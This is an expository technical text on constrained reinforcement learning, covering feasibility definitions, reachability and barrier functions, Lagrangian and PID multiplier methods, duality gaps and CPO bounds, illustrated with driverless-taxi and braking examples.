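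In another task, a robot had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden zone, with a cost budget of 20. A learner with no constraint already had an average cost of 16.18, so CPO could meet its limit on the average without reducing the cost. CPO averaged 17.92, and one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. A learner that limited the CVaR of the worst 1% averaged only 0.93, but one episode in a hundred still had a cost of 33 or more. Sauté RL averaged 0.19 and had a cost of zero in at least 99% of episodes. In separate tests of the trained policies on this kind of task, a few Sauté RL episodes exceeded the budget.

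### One bad scenario

Violations can also cluster in one kind of situation. Bagci and colleagues studied planning in a wargame simulator, where a policy chooses one plan for each simulated mission and a mission counts as a violation if it breaks at least one fixed limit. They trained seven learners on five scenarios, with 8,000 missions and three random seeds each, then tested every policy on 200 new missions per scenario. The permitted violation rate was 5%.

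Four of the learners had a budget of 5% for the average violation rate over all scenarios. They produced twelve trained policies, giving 60 combinations of policy and scenario. When each policy always used its most probable plan, the observed violation rate was within 5% in 56 of the 60 combinations. Two of the four exceptions came from policies that met the overall budget. One violated a limit in 3.4% of all test missions but in 17.0% of those in one scenario. The other's rates were 3.9% overall and 19.5% in one scenario. Neither policy violated a limit in the other four scenarios.

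With five equally common scenarios, an average limit of 5% allows a violation rate of up to 25% in one of them if the other four have no violations. If the bad scenario made up half of all missions instead of a fifth, the policy with the 19.5% violation rate in that scenario would violate a limit in almost 10% of missions, about twice the allowed average.

The results were worse when the policies chose plans at random according to their own probabilities, with the observed rate exceeding 5% in 15 of the 60 combinations. Bagci and colleagues attribute part of this to unfinished training, since many policies had not settled after 8,000 missions.

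They also built a learner that aims to limit the violation rate in each scenario. It must either choose a plan whose risk, as estimated by a learned model, is acceptable or stand down. Its observed violation rate was at most 3% in every scenario, and its reward was close to that of the best learners with an average budget. It still had 35 violations in 6,000 test missions, which is within its 5% limit but would break a hard rule.

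## The different meanings of "feasible"

In ordinary English, a feasible plan is one that somebody could carry out, but in optimisation, a feasible solution is one that satisfies every constraint, however poor it is otherwise. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the second meaning, but they apply the word to policies, states, training updates and whole problems. What it guarantees differs with each use, and the table distinguishes five of them.

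| Meaning | Promise | Cases covered | What it is relative to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some policy satisfies the constraints | The problem as a whole, with no particular policy named | The modelled environment, costs and budgets, and the kinds of policy allowed |
| Bounded updates | Each new policy in training stays within the budget or close to it | The expected cost of every intermediate policy | The training environment, as estimated from recent samples |
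| Convergence | The average over training, or its limit, satisfies the budget | The sequence of policies, any one of which may exceed the budget | The training environment, after enough steps |
| Confidence | The policy that training returns satisfies the budget with a stated probability, such as 95% | One policy, with the other 5% reserved for unlucky data | The process that generated the data, and the theorem's assumptions |
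| Persistence | From this state, a policy can keep the rule for ever | Every later step from that state | The modelled dynamics and the limits on actions, often without any randomness |

One sentence can combine several of these meanings. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the safety constraint "remains feasible throughout learning", meaning that at least one candidate policy always satisfies it in the sampled models. The proof assumes that certain policies known in advance satisfy the constraint with some margin. The guarantee holds only if a statistical "success event" occurs, so it combines a claim about existence with a claim about confidence.

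Bounded updates, convergence and confidence describe what a training method achieves. Existence and persistence have to hold first, because no training method can find a compliant policy if none exists, or keep a car within the rules once it can no longer stop in time.

### Whether any policy satisfies the rules

It is easy to show that a feasible policy exists if a taxi may stay in the depot. It is harder when several rules apply at once and the taxi has to do some work. If the constraints limit only expected costs and the policy may choose at random, linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the best feasible policy efficiently. But random choice has drawbacks on the road, and McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. A *deterministic* policy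 is easier to predict because it always does the same thing in the same situation.

Suppose a company must assign five trips, of 3, 5, 8, 9 and 11 hours, to two human drivers, and each may legally drive at most 18 hours that week. The trips total 36 hours, so each driver would need exactly 18. No combination of these trips adds up to 18, so no deterministic policy is feasible. If the dispatcher instead assigns each trip by tossing a coin, each driver's *expected* total is exactly 18 hours. This policy satisfies each driver's limit in expectation, but one driver exceeds the legal limit every week.

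With five trips, the dispatcher can check all 32 assignments by hand. Each additional trip doubles that number, so 40 trips allow more than a trillion. Computer scientists call this the partition problem and classify it as NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most of them doubt, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Finding a feasible policy can also be computationally hard. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study limits that the running total of cost must never exceed. They prove that finding any feasible policy is NP-hard with two or more such limits. According to McMahan, finding a feasible deterministic policy is also NP-hard under two limits on expected cost, and even a single limit on the probability of a violation makes the search NP-hard.

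These results describe the worst case. McMahan and Zhu also show that the problem becomes tractable when costs can be written with few digits, such as whole hours, and there are few constraints. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for a fixed number of constraints of almost any common type. The algorithm either returns a policy or correctly reports that no policy meets the budgets. Any policy it returns earns at least the best reward possible within the budgets, but may exceed each budget by a small amount ε.

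That small excess can matter in law. With ε set to one hour, the algorithm could assign 17 hours to one driver and 19 to the other, which would put the second driver over the limit. If costs are whole numbers and the limit applies to every outcome, the designer can avoid this by choosing an ε below one. If the limit is on an average or a probability, a smaller ε doesn't remove the excess. The algorithm also needs to know every transition probability in advance, and these aren't known for a taxi in traffic.

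A guarantee that a feasible policy exists may be of little practical use. A taxi company, for example, gains nothing from learning that it could obey every rule by keeping its cars parked. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard, even when the policy may slightly exceed its constraints. In the problems constructed for the proof, an exit action ensures that a feasible policy always exists, so the difficulty is finding one that earns a good reward.

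### When no policy does

If no policy satisfies the constraints, McMahan and Zhu set the value of the problem to minus infinity and their algorithm returns "Infeasible". This result depends on the rules, the model and the permitted policies, and changing any of them can reverse it. For example, the dispatcher could hire a third driver or refuse a trip, or the legislature could raise the limit to 19 hours, which would make the assignment of 17 and 19 hours lawful.

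The reverse can happen just as abruptly. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best achievable reward can drop sharply after a slight change in a cost or budget. A small amendment to a legal limit may therefore leave a company with no compliant policy, rather than gradually reducing performance.

A method that learns by trial and error will often return a policy that exceeds some budget rather than report that the problem is infeasible. The designer cannot tell from that policy alone whether the rules conflict or the training failed, and the law applies in either case. If the rules conflict, someone has to rank them, as in the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, or keep the taxi out of situations where they clash.

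### A car that can no longer stop

Persistence is a property of states. Consider a car on a dry road that travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2b = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres,

where v is the speed and b the strongest braking. If the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car has hit nothing and broken no rule, but it is already too late. Under full braking it reaches the obstacle after about 1.4 seconds, still moving at almost 9 m/s. A cost that counts collisions stays at zero throughout those 1.4 seconds.

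The *feasible region* of this problem is the set of states from which the car can avoid the obstacle forever. It contains every combination of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/16.

The school bus rule has its own feasible region. Suppose a bus has pulled over but not yet switched on its red lights. A taxi approaching at 20 m/s must start braking at least 25 metres away to be sure of stopping behind the bus. To obey the rule in every case, the taxi has to brake before the rule requires it to.

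Engineers met this problem long ago in *model predictive control*, where a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Suppose the controller looks one second ahead and accepts any plan that avoids a collision within that second. At 20 metres from an obstacle, it can accept full braking, because the vehicle would travel only 16 metres in that second. Within about 0.4 seconds, no acceptable plan is left. *Recursive feasibility* rules this out by requiring that every permitted action leave a permitted action at the next step.

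### Constraints in the computation and in the world

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea from model predictive control to learned policies, which may satisfy no constraint at all early in training. They first separate two constraints that other work often treats as one. The *real-time constraint* applies indefinitely in the real world, and the designer cannot change it. The *virtual-time constraint* is used in the computation. The designer chooses it, and it usually covers a limited number of steps. It must be at least as strict as the real-time constraint at the present step, but it may not account for what happens later.

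A state is *initially feasible* if some policy satisfies the computed constraint from there. It is *endlessly feasible* if, in addition, every such policy leads only to states where the constraint can again be satisfied. The word "every" makes this stricter than the usual form of recursive feasibility, which requires only that some suitable action exist. Yang and colleagues use the stricter condition because the controller chooses among the permitted actions by reward, and the most rewarding one may lead to a state where the constraint can no longer be satisfied.

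The one-second constraint on the car fails in two ways. It accepts the state at 20 metres as initially feasible, although the car can no longer stop in time. It also allows a car 30 metres away, which can still stop in 25, to hold its speed for another 0.3 seconds, when it is 24 metres away and can no longer stop in time. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if the computed constraint is weaker than the real one, weakening it further can only enlarge the set of initially feasible states and shrink the set of endlessly feasible ones.

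They tested this with a simulated car that could brake at 10 m/s² and made ten decisions a second. With a short look-ahead, the predictive controller crashed from states where a longer look-ahead would have let it stop. With a look-ahead of ten steps, or one second, it avoided a crash from almost every state where that was possible. A car that needs 2.5 seconds to stop, like the one above, would need a longer look-ahead.

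### One policy's region and the largest region

The region d ≥ v²/16 is the largest possible, because it assumes that the car brakes as hard as it can when it has to. A policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s², perhaps for the passengers' comfort, needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the car is travelling at that speed 30 metres from the obstacle, the state is feasible in the sense that *some* policy avoids the obstacle, even though this one hits it.

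Yang and colleagues prove that any policy's feasible region lies within the largest feasible region. After 10 training iterations, their learned policies had small feasible regions and crashed from many high-speed states, but after 10,000 iterations the regions were close to the largest one.

Authors use "feasible" to describe different regions. *FAITH* (2026) calls a state feasible if some policy could avoid the unsafe states indefinitely from there, which describes the largest region. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), the region depends on the policy, and a *policy* is feasible if its region contains at least one state. By that definition, a driving policy that never uses the pedals is feasible, because its region includes the state in which the car is parked.

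### Functions that mark the boundary

A controller can't check infinitely many future steps each time it acts. Yang and colleagues therefore use a *feasibility function*, F, which assigns a number to each state so that the states where F ≤ 0 form a feasible region. The controller can then check one inequality at the current state instead of one for every future step. There are several ways to build such a function.

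The most basic approach is to find a *control invariant set*, a set of states from each of which some action leads to another state in the set. If no state in the set violates the rule, a car that starts in the set can stay there and comply forever. The set need not be the largest one. For example, a designer could keep the car at least 50 metres away at 20 m/s and scale that distance with the square of the speed, even though the brakes could stop the car in a shorter distance.

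A *barrier function*, B, marks such a set and also limits how quickly the car may approach its edge. B must be positive wherever the rule is broken. In each state, some action must also bring about a next state x′ for which

B(x′) ≤ (1 − α) B(x),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a car at B = −10 may move to −9 but no closer to zero, and from there to −8.1. B can approach zero but never cross it.

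For the braking car, Yang and colleagues use B = kv² − d. With their braking limit of 10 m/s², k = 0.05 gives the largest feasible region and requires a distance of 20 metres at 20 m/s. A value of k = 0.5 requires ten times that distance, or 200 metres. The car with weaker brakes could no longer stop in time from 20 metres at that speed, so using k = 0.05 for it would be dangerously wrong. A wet road can make the function wrong for the first car too, by weakening its braking.

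A *reachability value* measures the worst moment still to come. Let h(x) be positive when the rule is broken. If the car follows the best possible policy, the value is the highest h it will ever meet, and it satisfies

F(x) = max{ h(x), min over actions of F(x′) }.

For the car, h = −d and F = v²/16 − d. At 20 metres F is +5, because the car needs five more metres of road than it has. At 30 metres F is −5, and the car has five metres to spare.

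Engineers can compute this value on a grid of states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, put the practical limit at about six variables. For systems with more, researchers usually train a neural network to approximate the value.

### What goes wrong when the function is learned

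Near the boundary, F is close to zero, so a small error can change its sign and label a lost state as safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) adds that controllers also use the slope of F to choose an action, so a wrong slope can produce the wrong action even where the sign is right.

Some of the error comes from the learning target itself. To make learning converge, researchers commonly add a discount factor:

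F(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ max{ h(x), min over actions of F(x′) }.

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true value. For the lost car at 20 metres, with ten decisions a second, γ = 0.99 gives about +3.8, which still marks the state as lost. With γ = 0.9, the collision 14 steps away is discounted too heavily and the solution is about −8, so even a network that learned it perfectly would classify the state as safe.

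Jang and Xiao found a bias in another standard approach, which trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation in continuous time. For avoidance problems without outside disturbances, they prove that a function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still overstate safety, but can never understate it. They then tested several learned models on a simple simulated vehicle among obstacles. They started the vehicle only in states that a model classified as safe and let it follow that model's safety policy. In the worst setting for the worst model, 14.6% of these runs ended in a collision.

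Jang and Xiao's own method trains the network to err on the side of caution, as *ConDR* (2026) also aims to do. The method had no collisions in the nine settings that matched its design, but it failed in more crowded scenes. They claim no formal proof for the trained network. Its safe sets in these tests also covered only one second ahead, which would have been too short to identify the lost car.

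Hand-built functions are not necessarily better. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared hand-built and learned functions on a simulated race track simple enough for them to compute the largest safe region numerically. They then used each function to correct the same racing controller in 100 trials. The table shows results for five of the methods, averaged over repeated training runs for the learned ones.

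| Method | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Trials without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-order barrier function, hand-built | 25.5% | 12.9% | 68% |
| Backup barrier function, hand-built | 2.4% | 7.2% | 73% |
| Reachability value, reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 5.9% | 99% |
| Reachability value, trained on the equation | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Barrier function, learned | 0.0% | 36.8% | 100% |

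The high-order barrier function accounted for the track's edges but not the limits on speed and turning. The backup function's boundary was fairly accurate, yet more than a quarter of its trials ended in a collision. Wang and colleagues suspect that smoothing the function distorted its slope. The learned barrier function had a perfect safety record but ruled out over a third of the safe states. Wang and colleagues warn that learned functions carry no guarantee by themselves, because of approximation error, and recommend checking them after training.

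### Testing the word on three abstracts

In the abstract of *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say that earlier methods often produce "infeasible policies during training" and that theirs addresses "policy feasibility". A policy is feasible if its expected cost is within the budget, and they address feasibility by bounding each update. Their theorem limits the cost after an update to the budget plus some slack.

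In Sun and colleagues' tests of the trained policies, the average cost was below the limit of 25 on six of eight tasks and about 30 on the other two. On one task, where a simulated car drives in circles, the average was 16 with a standard deviation of 31. The standard deviation could not be that large if every run's cost were between 0 and 25, so some runs must have exceeded the limit. The policy was still feasible by their definition.

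*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) refers to a "feasible set where there exist violation-free policies". This is persistence, which is much closer to what a hard rule requires. But in a random environment, even the safest policy may have some chance of a violation from a large share of states. The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no boundary with a probability of violation that the system has to learn to estimate.

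The abstract defines feasibility as persistence, but the result proved for the learning method is convergence to a locally optimal policy. According to the abstract, a system outside the feasible set will also enter it "whenever possible". The proposition behind this claim assumes a deterministic environment, an infinite horizon and a discount factor close enough to 1.

The abstract of *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "feasible" to describe a set of conditions, including the starting state and the dynamics, for which a safe policy exists, rather than a policy or an update. No single policy could stop the car from 20 m/s at every distance between 10 and 100 metres, because the car needs at least 25 metres to stop. In a complex system, the designer seldom knows where the boundary between feasible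 and infeasible conditions lies.

So and colleagues have the learner search for conditions that can be handled safely while it trains a policy for them. A taxi operator could use the result to decide where and when to drive. But if the method leaves a condition out, the operator does not know whether no safe policy exists for it or the search failed to find one.

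## Training with penalties and bounded updates

Most methods for solving a CMDP are either Lagrangian or trust-region methods. Lagrangian methods penalize the policy for each unit of cost and adjust the penalty until the policy meets the budget. Trust-region methods, of which constrained policy optimization (CPO) is the best known, limit how far each update can move the policy and choose updates that should keep it near the budget. Both types control the expected cost C(π), and training normally ends before the taxi goes into service.

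### A price for violations

The *Lagrangian* combines reward and constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation".

To see why this expression represents the constraint, suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy's cost is above the budget, the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ without limit. If the cost is within the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the reward R(π). The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the budget.

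For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns r − λc. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Improve the policy for a while on the combined reward r − λc.
2. Measure C(π) and set λ to max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

The second update moves λ in small steps because the exact minimum is always at one end of λ's range. With the policy fixed, L is linear in λ, so the minimum is at zero if the policy is under budget and at the highest permitted value if it is over. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this switching between extremes "bang-bang" and propose a method that avoids it. Their method kept average cost within budget in all six of their test settings.

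### How the price overshoots

Suppose the taxi meets ten stopped school buses per hundred trips. Passing one illegally saves time worth between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely. If each illegal pass carries a penalty of λ points, the best policy passes whenever the saving exceeds λ, which gives 10 − λ illegal passes per hundred trips, or none if λ is above 10. The budget is one illegal pass per hundred trips, so the right penalty is 9.

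The policy starts out fully trained with the multiplier at zero. Because training takes time, we assume that each round moves the policy's cost only halfway to the optimal cost for the current multiplier. The multiplier then rises or falls by one point for each pass above or below the budget.

| Round | λ during the round | Passes per hundred trips | Excess over budget | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
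| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 15.25 |
| 4 | 15.25 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 15.63 |
| 5 | 15.63 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 15.31 |

The first update already sets the multiplier to the right value, 9. But the policy has not yet adapted to it, so the taxi still passes too many buses in round 2 and the multiplier keeps rising. By round 5 the multiplier is far too high, and the taxi soon passes almost no buses, fewer than the budget allows. The multiplier does not return to 9 until round 12. It then drops below 9, and by round 15 the taxi is over the budget again, at about 1.25 passes per hundred trips.

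One remedy is to change the penalty multiplier slowly and let the policy settle fully after each change. With a step size of 0.1, the example no longer overshoots, but after 20 updates the taxi still makes about twice as many illegal passes as the budget allows. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

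### Better controllers for the price

As long as the multiplier stays above zero, repeated updates add up to

λ_N = λ₀ + η × (sum of all past excesses over the budget).

Engineers call this kind of controller an *integral controller* because it responds to the accumulated error. Its weakness, visible in the table, is that the sum keeps growing as long as the cost exceeds the budget. The multiplier therefore peaks just as the cost reaches the budget, when the penalty should already be easing. Stooke and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated robots, where the cost and multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart.

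They replaced the integral controller with a PID controller, a standard design in industry that adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term, with weight K_P, shrinks as soon as the excess shrinks. The derivative term, with weight K_D, acts when the cost is rising, even below the budget. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term damped most of the oscillation and the derivative term could remove the initial overshoot. Speeding up the integral controller also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

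The extra terms have to be tuned, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, and later tests of PID were less favourable. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID and the plain update, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, PID had a lower average cost during training (13.7, against 16.7 for the plain update), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more, against 64 or more for the plain update.

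*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different controller. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) continuously estimates everything that pushes the cost away from its target, such as noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. PID is a special case of ADRC. The method also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and declines smoothly to d. If the taxi starts at ten illegal passes per hundred trips, the target starts there too, so the method deliberately tolerates violations early in training. During training on standard benchmarks, it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67% compared with earlier methods.

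Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that PID often fails to beat the plain update in practice. They add a penalty to the Lagrangian that grows with the square of the violation. This *augmented Lagrangian* responds at once to a large violation, while the multiplier is still adjusting.

They also use a separate multiplier for each state. A single multiplier applies equally on an empty motorway and beside a school, so it can make the taxi too cautious in one place and too reckless in the other. A car has too many possible states to list a multiplier for each, so a neural network computes the multiplier from the state. Such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier. A multiplier learned near a hazard can spread to safe states nearby, and the network can lose the multiplier for a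 hazard that the policy has stopped visiting. To counter this, they compute a target multiplier for each state and train the network to match it. In their experiments, this stabilised training and improved both safety and reward. Under standard assumptions, they prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the training settles on is feasible and optimal.

### Zero duality gap

For each penalty weight λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. The *dual problem*, which replaces the original one, is to find the λ that makes D(λ) smallest. D(λ) is never lower than the best reward within the budget, because every policy within the budget has a value of L at least as high as its reward. The difference between the smallest D(λ) and the best reward within the budget is the *duality gap*.

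In many optimisation problems the duality gap is positive, so no penalty weight reproduces the constraint exactly. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a CMDP has no gap if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin (Slater's condition).

The idea of the proof is geometric. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. The best reward at each level of cost forms a curve, and a penalty weight of λ selects the points where a line of slope λ touches the curve from above. For any two policies, a third exists whose cost and reward lie any chosen fraction of the way between theirs, so the curve has no dents that would keep a line from touching some of its points.

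For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ. This result assumes that the network can represent every kind of random policy, which they note commonly used networks often can't do. The gap can also reopen when the constraint has to hold over a range of environments, according to *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025).

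### When the average complies but the policy does not

A zero duality gap means that, with the right penalty weight, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. Training with that weight may still produce a policy that exceeds the constraint limit.

If every illegal pass in the example instead saves exactly 5 points, the best policy passes all ten buses per hundred trips when the penalty is below 5 and none when it is above 5. The best policy within the budget of one illegal pass per hundred trips would pass one bus in ten at random. That policy is optimal when the penalty is exactly 5, but so is every other policy, because passing and waiting are then worth the same. On the plot, the curve is a straight line of slope 5, so the penalty line touches it at every point when the penalty is 5.

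Suppose the policy adapts fully in each round, the step size is 0.1 and λ is at 4.95. The taxi passes every stopped bus it meets, which is nine passes over budget, so λ rises to 5.85. For the next nine rounds the taxi passes no buses, and λ falls by 0.1 each time until it returns to 4.95 and the cycle starts again. The ten policies average exactly one pass per hundred trips, but nine of them are stricter than the budget requires and the other passes every stopped bus. An engineer who stops training at a random moment has a one-in-ten chance of deploying the policy that passes every bus.

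The usual guarantee for Lagrangian training covers this average. The update rule gives, for N rounds,

average cost over all rounds − d ≤ (λ_N − λ₀) / (ηN).

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as N grows. Individual policies can keep violating the constraint even as the left-hand side shrinks, because slack in some rounds cancels violations in others.

To deploy the average, an operator would have to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each trip. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call this impractical and warn that any one of the stored policies may violate the constraints significantly. For the bus rule, the operator would knowingly let some trips run on a policy that passes every stopped bus.

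The cancellation also occurs in simulation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) counts violations without subtracting slack, and by this measure the total for standard Lagrangian methods can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the weakness of earlier bounds to the same oscillation, which prevents individual policies from being even approximately feasible.

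In some problems, no fixed set of penalty weights is enough to enforce the constraints. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. If one region has a higher weight, the robot has no reason to visit the other. If the weights are equal, the robot can earn the same reward by visiting only one region as by visiting both.

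### Guarantees for the last policy

Theorists have responded with methods whose guarantee covers the final policy, which they call the *last iterate*. Most of these methods add a small reward for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, so that each price has a single best policy that changes smoothly with the price. In the example with equal savings, the taxi would then pass each bus with probability

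1 / (1 + exp((λ − 5) / τ)),

where τ is the weight on randomness. With τ = 0.5, a price of about 6.1 gives a probability of one in ten. The multiplier can settle there, and the last policy then meets the budget.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first to bound how many updates the last policy needs to converge when the policy and the multiplier change at the same pace. Many of the later proofs assume that training can start in any possible state, which is hard to arrange in practice, or require the method to solve a full reinforcement learning problem before each change to the multiplier. Lu and colleagues remove both requirements. Their method brings the last policy within ε of the best reward and of satisfying the constraint, and their bound on the number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵, so halving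 the permitted error multiplies the bound by about eleven.

These results resolve the objection about averages over training, but only under narrow conditions. Lu and colleagues' theorems apply to policies stored as tables or built from a fixed set of features, whereas a driverless taxi would use a deep neural network.

### Bounding each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents CPO, a method that solves a small constrained problem from scratch at every update instead of gradually adjusting a penalty weight during training. It aims to keep each new policy close to the constraint limit.

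The difficulty is that the cost of a new policy is unknown until someone runs it. CPO therefore estimates the cost from data that the old policy π_k collected:

estimated cost of π = C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ).

The *cost advantage* A_C(s, a) is the extra cost expected from taking action a in state s and then returning to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The average uses actions from the new policy but states visited by the *old* one. This estimate, called a *surrogate*, is accurate for small policy changes but becomes unreliable when the new policy leads the taxi into different traffic situations.

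CPO therefore restricts each update to a *trust region*, the set of policies close to the old one. A policy is in this region if its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old policy, averaged over the visited states, is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Within the trust region, CPO picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d.

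Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy then satisfies

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² arises because a change in actions alters the states that follow, and the resulting errors accumulate over time.

With typical values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and with ε = 0.1, the excess is

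√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 140.

The usual budget in benchmarks such as CRAX is 25, but it normally applies to the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, so comparing the bound with it makes the bound look tighter than it is. If a robot spread a cost of 25 evenly over 1,000 steps, its discounted cost would be only about 2.5. If no step can cost more than 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100. For these values, the theorem permits an excess larger than the worst possible cost, so it doesn't rule anything out.

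A smaller trust region tightens the bound only slowly. Reducing the excess to 1 with the same ε would require a δ of about 0.0000005, roughly 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that guarantees every policy stays within the budget if the first one does, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

The bound also assumes that CPO knows the advantages exactly, but CPO estimates them from samples. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends CPO to limits on the probability of exceeding a cost, and says that its bounds share both weaknesses.

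Sampling error matters most for rare situations. Suppose the taxi must decide whether to pass a stopped bus at one step in 10,000. An update that changed its behaviour there from almost always waiting to almost always passing would add less than 0.001 to the average KL divergence, well within a limit of 0.01. The cost estimate should reflect the change, but a batch of 20,000 steps would contain only about two such decisions.

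### What CPO does in practice

The practical algorithm approximates the problem further, using a linear function for the cost and a quadratic for the divergence. If the policy exceeds the budget and no permitted update satisfies the approximate constraint, CPO makes a recovery update that reduces cost without considering reward. To leave a margin, Achiam and colleagues also added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

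"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training. A Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end but often exceeded it earlier in training. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly met the constraint until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

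Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. A penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to massive violations, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

CPO has fared worse in later benchmarks. In *GUARD* (2023), Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while CPO and its relatives earned almost as much reward as unconstrained learners but compromised safety, particularly on complex robots. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) compared multi-agent versions of the two approaches, in which several learners jointly control one simulated robot. The Lagrangian version had the lower cost on seven of eight tasks, averaging below 1 on six of them. On the eighth task, which used a swimming robot, it averaged almost 60, compared with 21 for the CPO version. CPO's theorem about each update is therefore little help in predicting which method will produce the safer policy.

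### Projection and "feasible" variants

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. The first improves the reward within the trust region and ignores the constraint. The second moves the result to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the budget. This makes it easier to recover when a policy has exceeded the budget. Across four tasks, the method averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods.

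The worst-case bound is the same as CPO's when the update starts from a policy within the budget, so the same values again give an excess of 140. If the starting policy is already over the budget, the bound is looser and grows with the size of the existing violation.

If a policy is far over the budget, the trust region may contain no policy within the budget, in which case CPO's update problem has no solution. Sun and colleagues address this by moving the constraint into the objective as an *exact penalty*, which is zero within the budget and rises in proportion to the excess. If the penalty coefficient is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the best solution stays the same. Each update then has a solution, whatever policy it starts from.

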